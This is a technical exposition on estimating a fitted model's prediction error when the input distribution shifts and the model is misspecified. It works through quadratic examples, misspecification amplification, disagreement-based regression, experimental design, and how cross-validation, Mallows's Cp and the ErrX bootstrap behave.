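# Estimating prediction error under distribution shift when the model is misspecified

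## Prediction error, covariate shift and misspecified models

A prediction model guesses an outcome from a set of inputs, and its prediction error is how far off its guesses are on average. People routinely fit a model on one population and use it on another. For example, a hospital might adopt a risk score built on another hospital's patients and want to know how accurate the score will be before any of its own patients' outcomes are known. It has both inputs and outcomes for the other hospital's patients, but only inputs for its own. Estimating prediction error under distribution shift means using these data to reliably estimate the model's error on the new population.

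A small example shows how held-out data can underestimate prediction error when the inputs shift. Suppose an outcome y equals x² plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. An analyst has observations only for x between 0 and 1, spread evenly, and fits a straight line. With plenty of data, the fitted line is close to x − 1/6. This line is never more than 1/6 away from the curve on that range, and its average squared prediction error is 1.006, of which 1 is noise that no model could remove. The analyst then uses the line for new cases with x spread evenly between 1 and 2. The curve is steeper there, so the line falls further below it as x increases. At x = 2, the curve is at 4 and the line is at 1.83. The average squared error over the new range is 2.34, but testing the line on held-out data from the original range would still have given about 1.006.

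### Training distribution, target distribution and target error

The training distribution, P, is the population behind the labelled data. The target distribution, Q, is the population that supplies the new cases, whose outcomes nobody has seen yet. A loss function puts a number on each miss, and for numerical outcomes the usual choice is squared-error loss, the square of the difference between the outcome and the prediction. The target error of a fitted model $\hat f$ is its expected loss on a case from Q:

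$$\mathrm{Err}_Q(\hat f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[(y-\hat f(x))^2\right].$$

Xu and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, call this the out-of-sample error. They estimate a slightly different quantity, an average over all the training outcomes that might have arisen at the same training inputs. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, average over whole training sets. Both averages smooth out chance variation in a particular sample, but they don't remove the effect of an omitted curve, which is present in every sample.

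P and Q can differ through covariate shift or conditional shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while the distribution of the outcome given the inputs stays the same. In the small case, the curve and the noise are the same on both ranges, and only the x values have moved. Under conditional shift, the relationship between inputs and outcome changes. If age is an input and a clinic's patients are older than those in the training data, but nothing else differs, that is covariate shift. If the clinic has a new treatment that lowers the risk at every age, that is conditional shift, and old outcomes are a poor guide to new ones even after reweighting. Telling the two apart requires outcomes from the target, which are missing. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, therefore list covariate shift among the assumptions that observable data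 cannot directly test.

Another condition, overlap, requires every region where target inputs fall to have positive probability under P. The small case violates it because no training input lies above 1. If one training case in twenty had instead come from between 1 and 2, overlap would hold, and each of those cases could count twenty times to make up for their rarity. Twenty is their importance weight, the ratio of the target input density to the training input density at that point. Ulichney and Coston make the somewhat stronger assumption that this ratio has a finite upper bound.

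The overlap condition can hold even when very few training points fall where many of the target inputs lie. Sugiyama and colleagues fit a straight line to a wave-like curve in an example they describe as "weak" extrapolation. Their training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1/2, and their target inputs follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 1/4. No importance weight exceeds about 29, so the overlap condition holds. But half of the target inputs lie above 2, where only three or four of the 150 training points are expected to fall.

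### Well-specified and misspecified models

A model family is the set of functions that a fitting procedure can return: all straight lines, for instance, or everything that a given neural network can compute. The true regression function, f(x), is the average outcome at input x. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, call a linear model correctly specified if some choice of coefficients reproduces f(x) for almost every x under both input distributions, and misspecified otherwise. "Linear" covers more than straight lines here. A model that has x² among its inputs is linear in this sense, and it would be well specified for the small case. (Some authors ask for more. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, require the family to contain the whole distribution of the outcome given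 the inputs, noise included. For the question of which line is best under squared error, the average is what matters.)

The best member of a misspecified family depends on the input distribution. The best linear approximation is the linear function with the smallest mean squared error under that distribution. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives it for the same curve, x² plus noise, under three input distributions. If the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the best line is flat, at height 1/3. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it is x − 1/6, and if from −1 to 0, it is −x − 1/6.

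Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) state in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that the coefficients of the best linear approximation depend on the input distribution if and only if the true regression function is nonlinear. They point out that two studies can therefore measure the same variables, fit the same model and report different slopes, even though the relationship is identical in both populations. The difference may be due only to covariate shift acting on a misspecified model, though it is easily mistaken for conditional shift.

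The part of the true function that the best approximation leaves out is the omitted structure. With $\ell(x)$ for the best linear approximation under P, every outcome splits into three pieces:

$$y=\ell(x)+\eta(x)+\varepsilon,\qquad \eta(x)=f(x)-\ell(x),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero at every x and $\eta$ is the omitted structure. Buja and colleagues call $\eta$ the nonlinearity. Under the distribution that defines the best line, $\eta$ averages to zero and is uncorrelated with the inputs, so it is easy to mistake for a little extra noise. Under another distribution neither property need hold. In the small case $\eta$ averages 0 between 0 and 1, and between 1 and 2 it averages 1, which is to say that the line runs a full unit too low there.

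This may be hard to detect from the training data. Buja and colleagues observe that a model is more likely to look well specified over a narrow range of inputs, because approximations work better there. The small case supports this. If the analyst added an x² term to the line as a check, the typical t-statistic on that term would be about the square root of n/180, where n is the number of observations, so it would take about 720 observations to reach 2, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

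### Why covariate shift harms one kind of model and spares the other

Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, is the standard reference on how covariate shift affects fitting. It compares ordinary maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable, with versions that give some training observations more weight than others. As the sample grows, equal weights are optimal if the model is correct, and importance weights are optimal if it is misspecified. At moderate sample sizes, the best choice lies between the two.

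The reason is easiest to see with least squares, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood when the noise is normal with constant variance. A straight line fitted to a curve cannot be right everywhere, so least squares keeps errors small where training inputs are common and allows larger ones where they are rare. If target inputs are common where training inputs are rare, the fitted line is the wrong one for the target, and more training data only makes the estimate of that line more precise. When the model is well specified, one set of coefficients is right at every input, so it is the best set under P, Q and any other input distribution that determines the coefficients. *Models as Approximations — Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines a regression quantity as well specified when it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs.

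Covariate shift can still hurt a well-specified model when the training sample is small. Coefficients estimated from a hundred cases are slightly off, and an error in the slope matters more at x = 2 than at x = 0.5. But Ge and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of well-specified parametric models, the excess loss on the target falls in proportion to 1/n as the training sample size n grows, up to logarithmic factors, with a multiplier that reflects how far the target inputs extend beyond the training inputs. They also prove that no other method can improve on maximum likelihood in this setting by more than a constant factor. This guarantee does not hold under misspecification, where they find weighted maximum likelihood to be optimal in certain worst cases.

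The effect also occurs beyond simple parametric models. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) study kernel ridge regression, whose model family can range from straight lines to very flexible curves. The method converges to the best approximation under the training inputs with equal weights, and under the target inputs with importance weights. The two approximations coincide when the family contains the true regression function.

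### Fitting a model and estimating its error

Fitting a model that does well on the target, discussed above, is a separate problem from estimating how well a given model does there. The literature often conflates the two, partly because both use the same formula, which multiplies each of the model's squared errors on the training data by its importance weight and averages the results. Zhang and colleagues note that, for any fixed coefficients and known weights, the expected value of this average is exactly the target error. To fit a model, one searches for the model that minimizes the average; to estimate a model's error, one computes the average on data not used to fit it. Sugiyama and colleagues use the average for both purposes but keep them separate, with weighted fitting for the first and a weighted form of cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on part of the data and scoring on the rest)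 for the second.

The two questions can have quite different answers. Suppose that the training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the target inputs from 0 to 1, with the same curve as before. The fitted line is flat, and by symmetry its average squared error is 1.089 on both populations, so an estimate from the training data is accurate. The fit is still poor, because the line x − 1/6 would have an error of 1.006 on the target. The reverse, a good fit with a poor error estimate, can happen when the model is well specified but the noise grows with x. The fitted function can then be exactly right everywhere while its error on the higher target inputs is well above anything in the training data.

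Ulichney and Coston ask only what loss a fixed predictor would incur on the target distribution, not whether a better predictor exists. The predictor can be anything, including a deep network or a language model used as a scorer.

Avoiding misspecification by using a model flexible enough to contain the truth still requires an error estimate. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) explain why in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, where they answer the criticism that one could use such a model instead of importance weighting. A model that is too flexible has very high variance, so in practice somebody has to choose how flexible to make it. People usually choose by cross-validation, but the ordinary cross-validation score is heavily biased under covariate shift.

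### Is misspecification the exception or the normal case?

Researchers disagree about how accurate to expect an error estimate to be when the model is wrong. Xu and Tibshirani propose estimators that generate artificial outcomes from the fitted model. These work to the extent that the model is approximately right. They also ran simulations with a deliberately wrong model. In the logistic regression simulations, no estimate they tried came close to the true error when the inputs also shifted. Xu and Tibshirani do not consider this a defect. They write that "Good performance under model misspecification is not a reasonable expectation" and explain that they included the setting only as a caution.

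Other authors treat misspecification as the normal case. Sugiyama and colleagues hold that any model used in practice will be misspecified "to a greater or lesser extent", so they do not assume a correct model anywhere in their theory. Buja and colleagues call misspecification "the rule rather than the exception" in real data. On this view, an estimator that needs a correct model does not address the situation people face in practice.

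Ge and colleagues take a third position, that modern models have so many parameters that they are "approximately" well specified. Gogolashvili and colleagues agree that extra capacity moves a model in that direction, but they add that even flexible families can exclude the true function, as when the family is smooth and the true function has a jump. An approximation that is good enough on the training inputs may also not be good enough on the target. In the small case, the straight line was approximately right between 0 and 1, but its mean squared approximation error was about 240 times larger between 1 and 2.

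## How an omitted curve changes the error on new inputs

The target error of a least-squares fit has three parts, and more training data shrinks only one of them.

### The three parts of the target error

Recall the split $y=\ell(x)+\eta(x)+\varepsilon$ into the best linear approximation under P, the omitted structure and the noise, and let the noise have variance σ² at every x. Least squares fits a linear model $\hat f$ to n training cases, and $\hat f$ settles on $\ell$ as n grows. On a new case from Q, the model misses by

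$$y-\hat f(x)=\varepsilon+\eta(x)-\big(\hat f(x)-\ell(x)\big).$$

Squaring this and averaging over Q gives

$$\mathrm{Err}_Q(\hat f)=\sigma^2+\mathbb{E}_Q[\eta(x)^2]+U_n,$$

$$U_n=\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\hat f(x)-\ell(x))^2\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\eta(x)(\hat f(x)-\ell(x))\big].$$

The products that involve ε drop out because the noise in a new case averages to zero at every x and is independent of the training sample. (If the noise variance changes with x, its average under Q replaces σ².)

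The first term is noise, the second is the mean squared omitted structure under Q, and $U_n$ is parameter uncertainty, the effect of estimating the line from a finite sample. Only $U_n$ depends on the sample. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap between the least-squares coefficients and their limits shrinks in proportion to 1/√n even when the model is misspecified, if certain moments are finite and no input is redundant. So as the training sample from P grows, $U_n$ goes to zero and the target error approaches σ² plus the mean squared omitted structure under Q.

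### A worked example

Let y = x + 0.5x² + ε, with noise variance 1 and training inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). The analyst fits a line with an intercept. Its slope in large samples is the covariance of x and f(x) divided by the variance of x. That is 1 + 0.5E[x³], which equals 1 because the third moment of a standard normal variable is zero. The intercept is the mean of f(x), which is 0.5. Hence

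$$\ell(x)=x+0.5,\qquad \eta(x)=0.5\,(x^2-1).$$

The curve lies below the line between −1 and 1 and above it everywhere else. Since E[x²] = 1 and E[x⁴] = 3 under P, the large-sample error on fresh training cases is

$$1+\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_P[(x^2-1)^2]=1+\tfrac14(3-2+1)=1.5.$$

Now let the target inputs follow N(m, s²). Then E[x²] = m² + s² and E[x⁴] = m⁴ + 6m²s² + 3s⁴. With s = 1, the same calculation gives

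$$\mathrm{Err}_Q=1+\tfrac14(m^4+4m^2+2)=1.5+m^2+\tfrac14 m^4.$$

| Target inputs | Mean squared omitted structure | Error of the fitted line | Error of the best line for that target |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), no shift | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| N(0.5, 1) | 0.77 | 1.77 | 1.50 |
| N(1, 1) | 1.75 | 2.75 | 1.50 |
| N(2, 1) | 8.50 | 9.50 | 1.50 |
| N(1, 0.1²) | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The curve, the noise and the fitted line are the same in every row. If we treat the training data as representative, the estimated error stays near 1.5. This is a good estimate for small shifts, such as m = 0.1, where the true error is 1.51. But the gap between the true error and the estimate grows with the square of the shift at first and later with its fourth power, so at two standard deviations the true error is more than six times the training error.

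Most of the error from omitting the curve comes from using the wrong line rather than from using a line at all. For target inputs from N(m, 1), the best line has slope 1 + m and intercept (1 − m²)/2. Its error is 1.5 for every m because a parabola has the same curvature everywhere. At m = 2, 0.5 of the mean squared omitted structure is unavoidable for any straight line, and the other 8 comes from using the fitted line, which has slope 1, instead of the best line, which has slope 3.

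Zhang and colleagues split the target error similarly, but they measure from the target's best coefficients instead of the training distribution's. Their terms are the noise, the mean squared approximation error under the target, and a term for the distance between the fitted coefficients and the target's best ones. The total is the same, but unlike $U_n$, their last term generally does not vanish as the sample grows when ordinary least squares is used with a misspecified model. At m = 2 it converges to 8.

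### How much the sample size matters

Their variance formula also shows how quickly $U_n$ disappears. For large n, the variance of the fitted intercept is about 1.5/n and that of the slope about 3.5/n. Both would be 1/n for a well-specified line with the same noise. The omitted curve causes the excess by acting as additional noise in the fit. For example, a sample that happens to include a few large positive inputs produces a steeper line.

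At m = 2, these variances and a small bias in the fitted intercept make $U_n$ about 23/n on average over training sets, compared with 6/n for the well-specified line. The 23/n average is roughly 0.23 with 100 training cases and 0.0023 with 10,000, while the mean squared omitted structure is 8.5 in both cases. A larger training set therefore barely reduces the average error on this target.

The error on the target varies a good deal around this average from one fitted line to another. The second part of $U_n$, which multiplies the omitted structure by the error in the fitted line, has a standard deviation of about 23/√n. With 100 training cases that is 2.3, so a particular line's error is typically between 7.4 and 12. If a sample happens to give a line that is too steep for the training population, that line fits the target better.

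### When the error falls instead

In the last row of the table, the target inputs are packed closely around 1, where the residual curve crosses zero. The line is nearly exact there, and its error of 1.01 is almost all noise. A training-based estimate of 1.5 would be about 50% too high. So when a model is misspecified, covariate shift can bias an error estimate in either direction.

Where overlap holds, a short identity gives the direction. Let w(x) be the importance weight. It averages 1 under P, so

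$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\eta^2]=\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\eta^2]=\mathbb{E}_P[\eta^2]+\mathrm{Cov}_P(w,\eta^2).$$

Apart from any change in noise, the large-sample error changes by the covariance between the importance weight and the squared omitted structure. This covariance is positive if the target distribution puts more weight on inputs where the line misses badly, and negative if it puts more weight on inputs where the line is close. It is 8 at m = 2 and −0.49 for the narrow target.

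The line's misses are also smaller than average near the centre of the training data and much larger in the tails. In the example, about 12% of training inputs lie further than 1.55 from zero, and these account for three quarters of the mean squared omitted structure of 0.5. The error therefore depends on the spread of the target inputs as well as their mean. If the target inputs follow N(2, 0.1²) instead of N(2, 1), the error is 3.3 instead of 9.5, because most of the 9.5 comes from inputs well above 2.

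### Why the residuals become correlated with the inputs

The omitted structure is uncorrelated with the inputs under P but may be correlated with them under Q. In the example, the curve rises above the line on both sides. A steeper line would fit the right tail better and a flatter one would fit the left tail better, and these effects cancel when the inputs are centred on zero. If the inputs move to N(1, 1), most of the left tail is gone. The omitted structure now averages 0.5, and its covariance with x is 1. Regressing it on x gives a slope of 1, so the best slope for that target is 1 higher than the fitted slope.

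Zhang, Ye and Li (2026), in *Bias-Aware External-Model-Assisted Inference in High-Dimensional Regression*, give the general formula. For a vector of inputs X, the best coefficients under a distribution Q differ from those under P by

$$\delta_Q=\mathbb{E}_Q[XX^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[X\,\eta(X)].$$

They call this the cross-term because it is nonzero only when the inputs have shifted and the model is misspecified. They estimate regression coefficients using an outside prediction model and a pool of inputs without outcomes, and their method first replaces the outside model with its best linear approximation. If the analyst computes that approximation on a pool whose inputs have shifted, the cross-term biases the final coefficients, and more data does not remove the bias. To avoid this, they compute the approximation on inputs from the same distribution as the labelled sample. A correct model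 has no cross-term under any input distribution, so a change in fitted coefficients can serve as a test of the model. *Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data* (2019) defines correct specification by this property, requiring the errors to average zero under every input distribution.

Some shifts leave the cross-term at zero even though the model is wrong. Zhang, Ye and Li point out an exception that covers the curve x² − 1. If several inputs each follow N(0, 1) and only the correlations between them change, an omitted curve of this form in one input stays uncorrelated with all of them. The error also stays the same, because that input's own distribution does not change.

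The error can still change when the cross-term is zero. Suppose the model omits the product of two standard normal inputs, which are independent in the training data and jointly normal with correlation r in the target. The product stays uncorrelated with each input, but its mean square rises from 1 to 1 + 2r², or 2.62 at r = 0.9. Comparing the inputs one at a time between the two populations would show no shift.

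### How large the distortion can get

The example covers only one curve and one family of shifts. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) study how large the error can be in general when misspecification and distribution shift occur together. They assume covariate shift with an importance weight that never exceeds a number C. They also assume that the model family contains at least one function $\bar f$ within a distance ε of the true regression function at every input, so ε measures misspecification, not noise. For simplicity, the family is finite and all outcomes and predictions lie between −1 and 1. The target can be any distribution that respects the limit C, and the learner knows nothing else about it.

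The large-sample bound takes two steps. Least squares chooses the function $\hat f$ with the smallest mean squared distance from the truth under P, and $\bar f$ is a candidate, so that distance is at most ε². Moving to Q multiplies each squared distance by its importance weight, which is at most C. Leaving the noise aside,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[(\hat f-f)^2]=\mathbb{E}_P[w\,(\hat f-f)^2]\le C\,\varepsilon^2.$$

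A finite training sample adds a term proportional to C/n, as if the sample were C times smaller. More data shrinks this term but not Cε². Amortila and colleagues call the multiplication of ε² by C "misspecification amplification". They find it surprising because the family contains a function, $\bar f$, with an error of at most ε² on every possible target, yet least squares can fail to choose it.

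They show that the bound is attainable with a family of only two functions. Take C = 25 and ε = 0.1. The training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, so the true regression function is 0.5 everywhere. The target inputs are uniform between 0 and 0.04. One function in the family predicts 0.6 everywhere. The other predicts exactly 0.5 above 0.04 and 0.99 below it. On the training distribution, the mean squared distance from the truth is

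- 0.1² = 0.01 for the first function, and
- 0.04 × 0.49² = 0.0096 for the second.

With enough data, least squares therefore picks the second function, whose mean squared distance on the target is 0.49² = 0.24, compared with 0.01 for the first. If the second function predicted values closer to 1, this distance could get arbitrarily close to 0.25. Held-out training data would not reveal this difference, because the coin flips add a variance of 0.25 to both errors, so the first function scores 0.26 and the second 0.2596.

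This is a worst case, and a large importance weight does not by itself imply a large error. For the narrow target in the quadratic example, the weight reaches about 16.6. The mean squared omitted structure is 0.5 under P, so the same argument limits it to 8.3 under the target, where its actual value is 0.01. For the targets N(m, 1) with m above zero, the theorem does not apply, because the weights and the line's errors are both unbounded.

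The assumption that some function in the family is close to the truth everywhere also matters. If the family contained only the second of the two functions, its misspecification would still be small on average under P, but any method that must return a member of the family would have the large target error.

### Disagreement-based regression

Amortila and colleagues propose a replacement for least squares, called disagreement-based regression, that avoids the amplification. In the two-function case, least squares picks the bad function because that function's small advantage over most of the range outweighs its large error below 0.04. Disagreement-based regression removes small advantages by comparing each pair of functions only at training points where their predictions differ by at least a threshold, which is three times ε in the main guarantee. On those points, it computes how much larger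 one function's squared error is than the other's. Each function's score is the largest such excess against any other function, and the method returns the function with the lowest score.

The threshold in the case above is 0.3, so the method ignores the 0.1 difference between the two functions over most of the range and compares them only below 0.04, where they differ by 0.39. The function that predicts 0.6 is clearly better there, so the method chooses it and the target figure is 0.01. The method does not require knowledge of Q.

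The general guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. As the sample grows, the mean squared distance on the target is at most 17ε² for any C. With ε = 0.1 that is 0.17, against a worst case of 0.25 for least squares at C = 25. When C is below 17, least squares has the better large-sample guarantee. A variant lowers the constant from 17 to 10 but learns more slowly from finite samples. The method also appears to be computationally intractable for large families, as its inventors acknowledge. It is best understood as a proof that the amplification comes from least squares and some related methods, and is not inevitable when the model is wrong.

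The star algorithm, a simpler alternative that can mix functions from the family, would return an equal mixture of the two functions here. In the limiting case its target figure is 0.09, which still grows with C. Another simpler alternative, minimizing the largest miss instead of the average squared miss, can give the wrong prediction even without shift. If an outcome is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the correct prediction of 0.25 has a largest miss of 0.75, but this method selects 0.5 because its largest miss is only 0.5.

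Importance weighting would easily solve the two-function case, because it would count only the training points below 0.04. Amortila and colleagues rule it out by assuming that the learner has no information about the target. An analyst who already has the target inputs has more information than this assumption allows.

The harsher assumption suits reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of decisions. A new decision rule can lead to situations that were rare in the training records, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Amortila and colleagues prove that their method also removes the amplification there if the records cover every situation a candidate rule might lead to. Earlier results show that the amplification is unavoidable under a weaker form of coverage.

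### Training inputs that the analyst chooses

Covariate shift is sometimes deliberate. In Bayesian optimal experimental design, the experimenter collects outcomes at the inputs that should be most informative about the model's parameters if the model is correct. The fitted model is then used to predict outcomes for inputs as they naturally occur.

In the quadratic example, suppose the experimenter can choose inputs between −2 and 2 and believes that the truth is a straight line. The most informative design under that belief places half of the observations at each end. In large samples, the fitted line is then x + 2. It passes through the true mean at both ends, so repeating the experiment gives an error of 1.0, and the residuals show no sign of a curve. For natural inputs from N(0, 1), the error is 3.75. A line fitted to a random sample from that distribution would have had an error of 1.5.

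Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Generalization Analysis for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, divide the error in this setting into three terms. With $\bar f$ now standing for the best function in the family for the target, and with the noise again left out,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[(\hat f-f)^2]=\mathbb{E}_Q[(\bar f-f)^2]+\mathbb{E}_Q[(\hat f-\bar f)^2]+2\,\mathbb{E}_Q[(\bar f-f)(\hat f-\bar f)].$$

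The first term is the misspecification that no training set can remove, and the second is the distance between the fitted function and the best one. The third can have either sign. If the fitted function departs from $\bar f$ in the same direction as $\bar f$ departs from the truth, the two errors add up, which Tang and colleagues call error amplification. If the directions are opposite, the errors partly cancel, which they call de-amplification.

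The two-function case is an example of amplification. Its error of 0.24 is the sum of 0.01 for misspecification, 0.152 for the distance between the two functions and 0.078 for the third term. If the fitted function instead predicted 0.39 everywhere, it would be 0.21 away from $\bar f$, which predicts 0.6, but on the other side of the truth, so the third term would be negative. The terms would then be 0.01, 0.044 and −0.042, for a total error of 0.012.

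De-amplification, where the third term is negative, can at most offset the second term. Since $\bar f$ is the best function in the family for the target, no choice of training data can push the error below the first term. For linear models fitted without constraints, the third term is always zero, because what the target's best line omits is uncorrelated under Q with every linear function. The experiment with inputs at −2 and 2 therefore has no amplification in this sense. Of its excess error of 2.75, 0.5 comes from misspecification and 2.25 from the distance between the lines x + 2 and x + 0.5. Tang and colleagues call the second term estimation bias, but more observations from the same design would not reduce the 2.25.

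They also extend the bound of Amortila and colleagues to include the relation between the two kinds of miss over the training inputs. For the two-function case with unlimited data, the extended bound is about 0.65, which is lower than the 0.75 implied by the constants in the original finite-sample proof but well above the 0.25 from the direct large-sample argument. The bound also requires overlap, which designed experiments often lack, as Tang and colleagues note. For example, no finite C exists when all observations are at two points.

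The experiments support the practical part of the analysis. Design methods led to better predictions when the inputs they selected resembled the target distribution and had a de-amplifying effect. When the model was misspecified, a selection rule that favored both information and resemblance to the target outperformed the standard rule.

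## What each kind of estimator reports when the model is wrong

The analyst has no target outcomes, so an error estimate needs a substitute for them. Cross-validation uses held-out training cases, model-based estimators use outcomes implied by the fitted model, and weighting methods use the training cases that most resemble the target. The choice of substitute determines how a curve omitted from the model affects the error estimate.

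The quadratic example, y = x + 0.5x² + ε with n = 100 training inputs from N(0, 1), can show what each method reports when the model is wrong. The hardest target is N(2, 1), where the fitted line, close to x + 0.5, has an error of 9.5.

### Cross-validation

In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the training cases into k groups, $T_1,\dots,T_k$. For each group, the analyst fits the model to all the other cases, which gives $\hat f_{-j}$, and scores it on the group left out:

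$$\mathrm{CV}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T_j}\big(y-\hat f_{-j}(x)\big)^2.$$

Cross-validation assumes only that future cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and it assumes nothing about the model. If each group is a single case (leave-one-out), the estimate's expected value is exactly the average error under P of a model trained on n − 1 cases. In the example that is about 1.55, of which 1.5 is noise and omitted structure and 0.05 is parameter uncertainty. The estimate's standard deviation from sample to sample is about 0.27. The formula doesn't use the target inputs, so its expected value is about 1.55 for every target, and the estimate converges to 1.5 as the training sample grows.

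Cross-validation does reflect the line's larger errors at extreme inputs. For least squares, the held-out residual for case i can be computed without refitting, by dividing the ordinary residual by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the case's leverage, or how strongly its outcome pulls the line towards itself. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) uses this formula to show where the cross-validation estimate comes from. In the example, hᵢ is roughly (1 + x²)/100, so a case at x = 3 has leverage 0.10 and its squared residual counts 23% more than in the training error. But such cases are as rare in the cross-validation average as they are under P, while under N(2, 1) about one input in six is above 3.

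### Mallows's Cp and the difference that fresh inputs make

Mallows's Cp, from 1973, estimates a narrower quantity, the in-sample error. This is the error on new outcomes at exactly the same inputs as the training cases. For least squares with p coefficients and residual sum of squares RSS,

$$C_p=\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{n}+\frac{2p\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The training error RSS/n underestimates the in-sample error because fitting pulls each fitted value towards its own outcome. On average, the shortfall is twice the mean covariance between outcomes and their fitted values. For least squares this shortfall is 2pσ²/n, whatever the true function. Cp adds it to RSS/n. If the analyst knows σ², Cp is therefore unbiased for the in-sample error even when the model is wrong, because the training residuals already include the omitted curve at those inputs. In the example, with p = 2 and σ² = 1, Cp averages 1.49.

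Analysts rarely know σ². The usual estimate, $\hat\sigma^2=\mathrm{RSS}/(n-p)$, is right only if the model is correct. Otherwise, it includes omitted structure as well as noise. In the example it converges to 1.5. It averages 1.48 at n = 100, but the calculations below use 1.5 for simplicity. With this estimate, Cp reduces to $\hat\sigma^2(1+p/n)$, which is 1.53 here.

Rosset and Tibshirani examine what happens when new cases arrive with fresh inputs from the same distribution. They write the error as

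$$\sigma^2+B+V+B^{+}+V^{+},$$

where B and V are the average squared bias and variance of the fitted model at the training inputs, and B⁺ and V⁺ are the additional bias and variance at fresh inputs. They prove that neither addition is ever negative for least squares. For normal inputs and a model without an intercept, the excess variance has an exact formula,

$$V^{+}=\frac{\sigma^2p}{n}\cdot\frac{p+1}{n-p-1},$$

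which holds whether or not the truth is linear. The excess bias has no such formula. It is zero if the model is right, and otherwise it depends on a curve that the analyst does not know.

In the example, B is about 0.47 and V is 0.02, while B⁺ is about 0.06 and V⁺ is 0.0004. Almost all of the gap between the in-sample error of 1.49 and the error of 1.55 at fresh inputs is therefore excess bias, so a correction for variance alone would miss almost all of it. The gap is small because 100 cases are plenty for estimating two coefficients. In Rosset and Tibshirani's simulations with 50 inputs and 100 cases, the excess bias was larger than B.

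A model-based estimate can miss a bias term even when the distribution does not shift. Rosset and Tibshirani recover this term by comparing leave-one-out residuals with ordinary ones. They can do this because the training data include some outcomes at extreme inputs. For the target N(2, 1), the corresponding excess bias is about 8, and most of it comes from inputs where the training sample has few or no outcomes.

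Treating the omitted curve as noise is often a good approximation when the distribution stays the same. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, study the gap between training error and error at fresh inputs when the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of cases. For least squares with fewer inputs than cases, their limiting formula depends on the nonlinearity only through its variance, which adds to σ². In the example, the formula gives a gap of 0.06, but the actual gap is 0.10 because a parabola is furthest from the line where leverage is highest. The difference is only a few hundredths, so an analyst who has seen the approximation work on fresh cases from P has little reason to suspect it.

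### ErrX: outcomes drawn from the fitted model

Xu and Tibshirani extend the model-based approach to a shifted target. Their estimator, ErrX, is a parametric bootstrap, and its direct form has five steps:

1. Fit the model to the training data.
2. At every training input and every target input, draw an artificial outcome from the fitted model. For a linear model this is the fitted value plus normal noise with variance $\hat\sigma^2$.
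3. Refit the model to the artificial training outcomes.
4. Score the refitted model on the artificial target outcomes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the scores.

The decomposition form starts from an estimate of the in-sample error, such as Cp, and uses the bootstrap only for the difference between the two sets of inputs. In each round, the analyst computes the refitted model's error on artificial outcomes at the target inputs and subtracts its error on artificial outcomes at the training inputs. The average difference is then added to Cp. (The printed algorithm scores the original fit in this step, but the proof uses the refitted one. With the original fit, the difference would average zero.)

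For least squares no simulation is necessary. With many bootstrap rounds, both forms give

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_X=\hat\sigma^2\left(1+\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\hat\Sigma^{-1}M_Q\big)\right),$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the training inputs and $M_Q$ is its average over the target inputs, with a constant 1 included in x for the intercept. The trace measures how far the target inputs extend beyond the training inputs. If the distributions match, it is about p and the estimate equals Cp.

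Xu and Tibshirani state the formula for target inputs with mean zero, and use the covariance matrix of those inputs in place of $M_Q$. If the target mean has moved, the formula needs second moments taken about the same origin as the training inputs, because a covariance matrix contains no information about the mean. Suppose the truth is a line with noise variance 1, and the target inputs follow N(10, 1). With 100 training cases, the correct error is about 1 + 102/100 = 2.02, but the formula gives 1.02 if it uses covariances.

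In the quadratic example $\hat\Sigma$ is close to the identity matrix, and the trace is 1 + E_Q[x²] = 2 + m² for a target N(m, 1). At m = 2 the estimate is

$$1.5\times\left(1+\frac{6}{100}\right)=1.59,$$

against a true error of 9.5. The estimate moves in the right direction, from 1.53 with no shift to 1.59, but only because an uncertain slope matters more at distant inputs. This adjustment shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In large samples ErrX converges to 1.5 for every target, the same limit as cross-validation.

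This happens because step 2 scatters the artificial outcomes around the fitted line, which makes the line the truth in the simulated world. Xu and Tibshirani's proof that ErrX is unbiased for a correct linear model shows the same thing in algebra. One term in the proof multiplies the training inputs by the real residuals, which contain everything the original line missed. Least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with the training inputs by construction, so this term is exactly zero even if the residuals trace out a parabola. The omitted curve can then affect the answer only through $\hat\sigma^2$, as 0.5 of extra noise spread evenly over all inputs.

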